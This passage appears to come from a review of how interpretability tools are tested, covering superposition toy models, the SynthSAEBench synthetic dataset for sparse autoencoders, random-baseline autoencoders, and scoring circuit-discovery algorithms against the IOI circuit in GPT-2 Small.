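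The fourth power penalizes large errors much more than small ones. One output that is wrong by 0.5 has the same total squared error, 0.25, as 25 outputs that are each wrong by 0.1. The fourth powers add up to 0.0625 for the single output and 0.0025 for the 25, so training now strongly favours many small errors over a few large ones. This penalizes a network that ignores 50 functions, because it makes large errors on all of them.

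The repaired network has 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time, and 50 neurons with no biases. It computes all 100 functions about equally well. By the fourth-power measure, the naive solution's error was about 28 times as large as the network's. Adding a constant offset for the ignored functions reduced this only to 26 times. Like the fourth power, exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 spread the error evenly over the functions. Because the task has no mixing, sharing neurons is the only plausible explanation for such a large improvement.

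The weights show how the sharing works. Each input connects strongly to 5 to 7 neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The strong connections have weights of about 0.34, and all the others are about −0.02. There are more than two million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, so 100 inputs can easily have different codewords that overlap very little.

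When an input is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate, and the small negative weights push the others slightly below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. When the input is negative, the neurons in its codeword stay inactive and the others activate only faintly. W_out then maps this pattern to the matching output. W_out is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of W_in, the matrix that comes closest to undoing W_in. Codewords overlap, so an active input leaks a little into other outputs. The network limits this leakage by scaling all its outputs down to about 81% of their correct values.

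To test the codewords, the researchers took the activations that one input produces, placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword, and checked which output was largest. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length, and the largest output always belonged to the second codeword. The input is therefore encoded in which neurons are active, not in the exact strengths of their activations.

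They also rebuilt the network from a much shorter description, consisting of the list of codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of W_out. The rebuilt network's error was 1.13 times that of the trained one. The next table compares the rebuilt network with other versions. In a regular code, all codewords have the same length and all neurons belong to the same number of codewords.

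| W_in | W_out | Error relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Regular codewords | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Regular codewords, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two weights | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, individually fitted weights | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
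| Trained codewords, two weights | Retrained | 1.06 |
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |

Hand-designed codewords did as well as the trained ones, provided they overlapped little. The particular codewords that training produces are therefore not very important, and two laboratories could train equally good networks with completely different ones.

The last 13% is harder to explain. The strong weights vary around 0.34, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a regular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The trained W_out also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse in ways that nobody has explained. Larger versions, with up to 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, had the same even spread of errors, but the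 researchers did not check them for codewords.

Other researchers have confirmed that the choice of loss makes the difference. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared the two losses across 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons, measuring how much the features interfere with one another under the best possible linear readout. Interference was within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum in networks trained with the fourth-power loss, but 19 to 32 times above it in those trained with the squared loss.

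Untrained random codes also came within 2% of the minimum, so low interference is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. A stricter measure is how many features can be active together before a linear rule fails to detect one of them in the worst case. With 50 neurons, the limit was about 4.5 for the fourth-power networks and 3.2 for random codes, so training improves the code, but fairly modestly.

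### Other trained examples

At about the same time, Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar mechanism in a network with a different task. The network has to report which few tokens of a large vocabulary are active, and it gives each active token the same output value regardless of input strength. A Bloom filter stores a set compactly. Each item is assigned a few positions in a list, and adding the item marks them. If all of an item's positions are marked, it probably belongs to the set, although other items may have marked them by chance.

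Gibson's network appears to work in the same way. Each token has a sparse binary code over the neurons, the hidden layer approximates the union of the active tokens' codes, and the output layer reads the tokens from this union. Gibson has not yet fully explained the mechanism. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the unexplained parts are nearly the same as in their own network, including the uneven weights inside the codes.

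Both networks resemble designs that theorists had already proposed. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each neuron in the layer connects to a small random selection of the features. If trained networks always followed such designs, the theory would supply the reference answer.

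Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on this very task and got something different. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the standard version had 1,000 neurons, so each neuron had to help with many pairs. Every neuron connected to every input, with one of only two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on which weight they give each member of the pair. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

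| Inputs | Both weights positive (A) | Only first positive (B) | Only second positive (C) | Both negative (D) | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First active | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second active | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both active | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column is 1 only when both inputs are active. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Even when Newgas gave the network one neuron for every pair, enough to compute each answer separately and perfectly, it still learned the dense circuit. Anyone who scored a tool against the obvious answer or the published construction would have marked a correct result as wrong.

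### What the earlier successes were worth

The APD and SPD results on the original model still accurately describe its weights. The pieces add up to roughly the right matrices, and the ablations show that each input needs few of them. The reanalysis changes how much we can conclude about the tools from those results.

W_in has 100 columns, one for each input. Because the inputs are active independently, a method that looks for rarely needed pieces should find one for each input that the network uses, whether the network computes 100 ReLUs in superposition or responds to all 100 inputs while mostly reproducing the mixing matrix. The 100 pieces that APD and SPD found were good evidence against the naive solution, which would have needed only 50. They could not show which functions the neurons were computing, because both methods would probably have found 100 pieces in either case.

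Neither decomposition led to the discovery of the mixing term. Bhagat and colleagues found it without an interpretability tool, by rewriting the task, setting M to zero and retraining. The same check was possible before anyone ran APD.

The problem probably extends to the deeper versions of the model. Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues added a version with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions. SPD succeeded on both, which Bushnaq and colleagues treated as evidence that it can find mechanisms spread over several layers. These networks have the same kind of embedding and residual connection, so their task also includes the mixing term, but nobody seems to have tested how much they rely on it. The results on the simpler model of superposition are unaffected, because its feature directions can be read from the weights.

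Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in July 2026 that they would use the repaired network to test APD, SPD and other methods. As of early December, no scores from such tests appear to have been published. The tests would be valuable because parameter decomposition is supposed to separate a circuit's real logic from the interference caused by overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues noted in September 2026 that no one had tested whether it does so against a ground truth with known interference. The repaired network could provide that ground truth, because its codewords show exactly which neurons two functions share.

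Scoring would be straightforward for W_in because the expected pieces are its 100 columns. W_out is still a problem because we know what it does (it is close to a pseudoinverse) but not whether a correct decomposition should treat it as one mechanism or 100. The researchers would have to decide this before running SPD, since last time the answer came largely from SPD's own output.

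## Large synthetic data sets with known features

A sparse autoencoder learns only from a large set of activation vectors, so researchers can test one without the network that would normally produce them. They choose a dictionary of feature directions and make each activation vector by adding together a few directions picked at random.

When a program generates the activations, the researcher knows every feature direction and exactly when each feature is active. Trained toy models don't guarantee this, because training can merge or drop some of the features the designer had in mind, and designers can misunderstand what their network does, as happened with compressed computation.

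Generated activations also take little enough computing to make on a large scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nearly all work on new autoencoder designs already includes a synthetic test, but the tests differ from paper to paper, and some have fewer than ten features. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 features. It generates about 300,000 activations per second on one GPU, and training an autoencoder on them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Properly evaluating one design change on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, according to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 post about the benchmark.

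### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

The features are random directions in 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature it overlaps most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a language model with 2,000 dimensions. The data set can match that overlap with far fewer features because overlap depends heavily on the number of dimensions and only weakly on the number of features.

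The generator decides which features are active by drawing a number for each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.645 for a feature that should be active 5% of the time. The numbers partly depend on 25 shared random factors, so some features tend to be active together. The intended firing rates are very uneven, like word frequencies, and range from 0.05% to 40%.

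The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, because concepts often form hierarchies. For example, a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one of four siblings can be active at a time. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

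Each active feature also gets a random strength, usually around 4 or 5. If a feature has a parent in a tree, its strength rises and falls with the parent's. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a small constant vector. An activation contains 34 active features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving the autoencoder only 4,096 dictionary entries, a quarter of the number of features. They reason that any autoencoder trained on a language model has fewer entries than the model has features.

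### Scoring direction and timing

The first score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures whether the dictionary contains the right directions. It is the average cosine similarity between dictionary entries and true features, paired one-to-one as described earlier. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.15. Chance therefore raises the score much less here than in the five-feature toy model, where random directions would have scored about 0.98.

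The second score, F1, measures whether the entries are active at the right times. It compares each entry with the true feature whose direction is most similar. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 inputs, and its entry is active on 120, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and recall is 90/100, or 0.9. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

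The benchmark reports the average over all entries.

### How the designs compare

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active entries small. They set the average number of active entries at various levels from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each.

| Design | How it limits active entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total strength of all entries | Poor on all measures in a version with a deeper hierarchy |
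| JumpReLU | Learns a separate threshold for each entry | Between Matryoshka and matching pursuit |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest entries across a batch of inputs | Almost the same as JumpReLU |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 entries must also reconstruct the input on their own | Best MCC and F1, poor reconstruction |
| Matching pursuit | Selects entries one at a time | Best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 |

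The best Matryoshka autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of about 0.78. Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples of each feature, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear rule to detect these features almost perfectly, but the autoencoders, which learn without labels, do not find all of it.

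An MCC of 0.78 is better than it looks because training for reconstruction limits the score. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that a dictionary of 4,096 entries reached only about 0.87 even when it was trained with the true feature activations as its input. A dictionary of 4,096 true directions would score 1, but a dictionary with too few entries can reconstruct activations better by mixing several features into one entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a fault that better designs should overcome.

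Researchers had already seen most of these patterns in language models. There, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on practical tests but reconstruct poorly, while matching pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on the tests. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are about equally good, and supervised probes beat all of them. Allowing more active entries also raises recall and lowers precision in both language models and the benchmark. The contrast between Matryoshka and matching pursuit persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the benchmark's firing rates, correlations and depth of hierarchy. These similarities are fairly good evidence that the benchmark is difficult in some of the same ways as a language model. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had found that these cause trouble, so some of the resemblance is by design.

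### Better reconstruction with worse features

Matching pursuit finds the dictionary entry that best matches the activation. It then subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats the search on what is left, for a fixed number of steps. This is more flexible than an ordinary encoder, which computes all the entries in one step.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its MCC and F1 fell. Every other design reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit probably improved because, when many directions overlap, a flexible method can find combinations of wrong entries that add up to the right vector. On a language model, where only reconstruction can be measured, this result would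 have looked like an improvement because the drop in MCC and F1 would not have been visible.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders easily overfit in this way, which might be why simple encoders are so hard to beat. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Chanin co-authored, makes that explanation less general. It presents BeFOND, which also works in several steps but keeps revising its estimate of every feature. If two features overlap and only the first is active, both match the activation to some extent. Once BeFOND attributes the activation to the first, little evidence remains for the second, so the second's estimate falls.

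Vafaii and colleagues prove that, for almost any dictionary, a one-step encoder that computes each entry from one fixed projection of the input cannot give the true probability that a feature is active. In their tests on SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap. When they removed the interactions between entries, recovery got worse as the overlap increased. They also gave the autoencoders 16,384 entries, one per feature, and BeFOND again did best, including on the rarest quarter of features. Working in several steps therefore does not by itself explain why matching pursuit failed. It may have failed partly because it never reverses an earlier choice.

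### A more crowded data set

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler data but packed the features much more tightly, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and about 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. They tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK. TopK keeps exactly the k strongest entries on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per input.

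When every feature was active equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, the features' firing rates ranged from about 6% to 0.0003%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

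These percentages give rare and common features equal weight, which makes the autoencoders look worse than they would if features were weighted by how often they occur. With these firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 inputs, so an autoencoder has few chances to learn them. Missing them hardly matters for reconstructing typical activations, but it could matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour.

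### How much any method could recover

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, offers a rough test of whether this data set is too crowded. It deals with recovering a list of n numbers, of which only k are not zero, from a smaller number of measurements. In this case, n is the number of features, k is the number active, and the measurements are the dimensions of the activation. For random directions, practical methods need a number of dimensions proportional to

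k ln(n/k)

with a constant that depends on the method but is often between 1 and 2. The rule assumes that the method already has the correct dictionary.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features (n) | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active at a time (k) | 20 | 34 |
| k ln(n/k) | 101 | 210 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Inactive features that seem stronger than a typical active one | about 40 | fewer than 0.1 |

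The last row comes from a simple calculation that assumes features are independent and all active ones have strength 1. The dot product of the activation with an active feature's direction is then about 1. For an inactive feature, it is a random number with standard deviation √(k/dimensions), or 0.45 in the first data set. About 1.3% of the 3,180 inactive features, or about 40, have dot products above 1 by chance. An encoder that picked the 20 largest dot products would therefore make many mistakes even with a perfect dictionary.

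The data set of Korznikov and colleagues is therefore at or slightly beyond the limit for practical methods, while SynthSAEBench has more than three times as many dimensions as k ln(n/k). Without noise, someone with the true dictionary could in principle identify the features even beyond this limit by trying every set of 20 and finding the only one that fits exactly, but there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ such sets.

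Crowding alone does not explain the other designs' failures. TopK learned almost every direction from the same equal-rate data, so the data contained enough information to learn them. Learning a direction can be easier than identifying the active features on one input, because mistakes on single inputs can average out over many examples. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active entries for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. The theorem of Vafaii and colleagues suggests a related reason. It covers the three designs that failed but excludes TopK, in which whether one entry is active depends on all the others.

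When features are active at uneven rates, TopK seems to have difficulty identifying which ones are active, separate from any difficulty recovering them. It explained only 71% of the variance, even though the features it recovered account for nearly all the activity. Some of its directions may be slightly wrong, but it probably also selects many wrong entries.

In other synthetic data, the learned dictionary appears to cause more of the error. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an iterative method with the true dictionary identified active features with at least 97% accuracy. The same method did not help with a dictionary learned by an autoencoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. Running an iterative method with the true dictionary on Korznikov and colleagues' data would show how much of the missing 29% any practical method could explain.

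Korznikov and colleagues also tried their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where crowding is much less of a problem. Their recovery score is the average similarity between each feature and its closest match, without one-to-one pairing.

| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
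| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is again the best, but Matryoshka, which had the best MCC and F1 in the benchmark's own tests, is the worst. Different scoring may explain part of this. The training recipes also differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka a special loss to revive unused entries, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own data set. Two laboratories can therefore rank the same designs differently on the same data, so a shared benchmark would need to standardize the training recipe and the score as well as the data.

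### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of handicapped autoencoder to check whether the usual scores would detect such a failure on a language model. The frozen-decoder version has random dictionary directions that never change. The frozen-encoder version has fixed random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each dictionary entry. The soft-frozen-decoder version can adjust its dictionary directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

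They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The close scores for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and editing mentioned earlier come from whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version did this well on all of them. For BatchTopK, these were the scores for variance explained, for detecting a concept from a single entry, and for editing one fact without disturbing others:

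| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are still small, given that researchers use these scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found real features.

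The soft-frozen version, which produced the most striking results, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, so every entry could learn to point partly towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. It fell to 0.554 with completely fixed directions, so the editing score does depend partly on what the dictionary learns.

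TopK had no visible advantage on Gemma, where its handicapped versions also scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setting was simple. They may be right, but scores that barely differ between trained and random dictionaries cannot show whether TopK recovers more true features than other designs.

### Features without computation

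Generated data can expose only the problems whose causes the designer includes. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example. Some autoencoder entries never activate on any input. With the same settings, almost none of the entries were dead in this way on GPT-2, but 72% were on the protein model AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues traced much of this to activations with a large constant offset. An entry that points away from the offset starts with a signal so negative that no input can activate it. They define γ as the size of the offset divided by the size of the variation between inputs, and derive the share of entries that start out dead in this way:

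Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value, and 4.26 applies to a sample of 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 almost no entries start out dead, while at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, 39% do.

The formula closely matched generated data with adjustable offsets. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of such entries. Subtracting the average activation before training removed the problem. This finding from synthetic data carried over to real networks, but SynthSAEBench would probably not have revealed it, because its added offset has a length of only 0.5, compared with an average activation length of 28.

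The data sets are also built so that every feature is a single direction and few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are based on the same assumptions, so even a perfect score would not show whether real networks satisfy them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, and hope to add features that occupy curved surfaces, although they expect scoring these to be difficult. They also cannot match the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to those of a language model, because nobody knows the true values.

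The most basic limitation of these data sets is that no computation uses the features. In a language model, later layers compute an output from the activations, so a researcher can remove a feature and see how the output changes. Generated activations have no later layers, so an autoencoder can be scored on whether it finds the "dog" direction, but not on whether that direction affects an output. Circuit discovery and parameter decomposition can't be tested on these data at all, because they need a network to analyze.

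## Published circuits in language models, and whether one circuit is correct

Unlike generated activations, a trained language model provides a computation to analyze. It also tests a tool under the conditions the tool will face in practice: features nobody chose, many components performing other tasks, and kinds of redundancy a designer might not think to build in. But the true circuit is unknown, so researchers have often scored their tools against circuits that other people found by hand.

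### The indirect object identification circuit

The best known of these circuits is in GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how the model completes sentences such as this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

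A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Copy information about the word before, the first "John" |
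| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "went" and so also detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
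| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends to one destination with the signal it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three heads had a large positive effect directly on the output. These heads copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They then looked for the heads that control where the name movers attend, and for the heads that supply those. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more, so the model works partly with pointers to places in the sentence.

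When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because backup heads took over. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions systematically miss redundant causes of this kind.

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by ablating everything outside it, replacing each activation with its average over sentences that had three different names. This removes information about which name to output but preserves the information that a name comes next. The circuit alone produced an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

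The circuit also had to be complete, meaning that it and the model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. It passed when heads were removed at random or one group at a time. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original effect. This failure did not show up in the faithfulness score. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the published circuit was 0.46 away.

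The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When they added a mention of John instead, as a control, this happened only 0.4% of the time. This is better evidence than the 87%, although someone could have thought of this test without studying the model's internals.

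Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their investigation. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The published circuit therefore describes only the attention heads and omits other parts the model needs.

### How the circuit became an answer key

IOI is convenient for testing because the answer is a single word and the sentences are easy to vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives another common reason for choosing it: new findings can be compared with existing work on the circuit. Researchers have also built a simplified version into an InterpBench network. None of this makes the original list of heads more certain. Wang and colleagues listed 26 heads, but later comparisons have used 18 or 15.

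Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used the 18-head version. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of six published circuits, and let it run experiments to find out what each component does. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the human ones. The agent seemed to do fairly well. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

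Haklay and colleagues scrambled the results of the agent's experiments to varying degrees, and its accuracy fell sharply once the scrambling was severe, so it must have relied partly on the experiments and not only on memory. Still, published answers are poor tests for language models, which may recall them from training. Tools that use only gradients or ablations do not have this problem, because they are not trained on published papers.

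The human answers can also be wrong. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M labelled one head a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost points, perhaps unfairly.

### Six algorithms on one circuit

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that runs many circuit discovery algorithms in a common format. The paper uses it to compare six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small: ACDC, three versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), IBCircuit and contextual decomposition (CD-T). IBCircuit learns a mask that keeps as little of the network as possible while preserving the behaviour. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an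 irrelevant part and follows both through the network, without using gradients.

Seth and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale set by two runs of the full model:

F(C) = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

Here y is the logit difference, "clean" is the original sentence, and "corrupt" is an altered sentence with a different answer. A circuit that fully restores the model's behaviour scores 1, and one that does no better than the altered sentence scores 0. F has two versions. For the patching score, everything outside the circuit takes its activation from the altered sentence. For the ablation score, everything outside is set to zero. A separate measure counts how many of 15 published heads are among each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components.

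| Algorithm | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads found, of 15 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP with an adaptive path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T has a perfect ablation score but finds none of the published heads. The algorithm that finds the most published heads has the second-lowest ablation score. It is therefore unlikely that both columns measure correctness.

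The zero is less striking than it looks, though, because twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP layers, which the answer key leaves out. That left only three places for attention heads, and three heads drawn at random would miss all 15 published ones about 72% of the time. CD-T was arguably right to rank the MLP layers highly, because the model cannot do the task without most of them.

The two columns also cover circuits of different sizes. The overlap is computed on the top 15 components, but the faithfulness scores are for a circuit that keeps 70% of the components at the setting Seth and colleagues used, or about 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP layers. CD-T's full circuit probably contains many of the published heads, ranked below the top 15. A circuit that keeps most of the network is also more likely to be faithful, so a perfect score is weak evidence that CD-T found a second,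 independent mechanism.

ACDC's poor result has a similar explanation. The algorithm normally determines how many edges to keep, and Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to forcing its output into a fixed number of components. The comparison used one random seed, so small differences between algorithms are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### The ablation defines the question

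The gap between the patching and ablation scores also appears in models other than GPT-2 Small. Seth and colleagues ran EAP with integrated gradients on IOI and a number-comparison task in six language models. All 12 patching scores were at least 0.91, but the ablation scores ranged from 0.24, for IOI in Gemma 2 2B, to 1.00, for IOI in Phi-2. The method therefore appears to work everywhere when judged by patching alone, but to fail on Gemma when judged by ablation alone.

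Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 how much such choices matter by retesting published circuits. The 87% for the IOI circuit comes from ablating whole heads outside it. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including ones the published circuit does not contain, such as those from the previous token heads straight to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the unlisted connections, the score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit was then a less faithful copy, because it separated the two names more strongly than the whole model does.

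The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose that the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. The ratios for the two sentences are 75% and 200%, so the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages. Miller and colleagues found that few individual sentences scored close to 100%, and that some scored above 10,000%. Sentences that start with the names in the order "John and Mary" also scored consistently higher than those that start with "Mary and John".

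Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation. Setting a component to zero removes everything it carries, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the parts that work this out. Replacing the component with its average over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that choose between the names. Researchers could reasonably look for either circuit.

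This is also true of networks with a known program. An earlier test of ACDC and two other tools used two networks compiled with Tracr. Its reference answer was the set of edges needed under zero ablation, but the tools searched for circuits by substituting activations from other inputs. Some information the program needs is the same on every input, so substitution doesn't change it and can't show that the edges carrying it are needed. Two of the tools also ablated nodes, although the answer was a list of edges. All three scored fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the answer using activation substitution and made all three tools work on edges, every tool recovered the circuit perfectly.

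Which circuit is correct depends on the kind of ablation, so a reference has to state the ablation it uses. Some circuits are still better than others. Once the question being asked is precise enough, one kind of ablation usually fits it better than the rest. The mistake in the Tracr test was to run the tools on one question and score them against the answer to a different one.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

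Even with the ablation fixed, a discovery algorithm can return a different circuit each time it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate computed from a sample of inputs, and reports that EAP with integrated gradients returned many different circuits in GPT-2 Small as the discovery settings changed. Seth and colleagues reported better stability for the same method. When they compared circuits from runs on different samples, 80% to 92% of the components in either circuit were in both. But circuits that keep 70% of the network overlap heavily by chance, and two random selections of that size would share about 54% by the same measure.

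*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task to test whether the different circuits do different things. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to continue with D. The tokens' meanings are irrelevant, so the task stays the same whichever tokens appear. The experimenters sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

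The circuits looked specialised, because those for rare tokens were consistently larger and each frequency band had edges that the others lacked. From the diagrams alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

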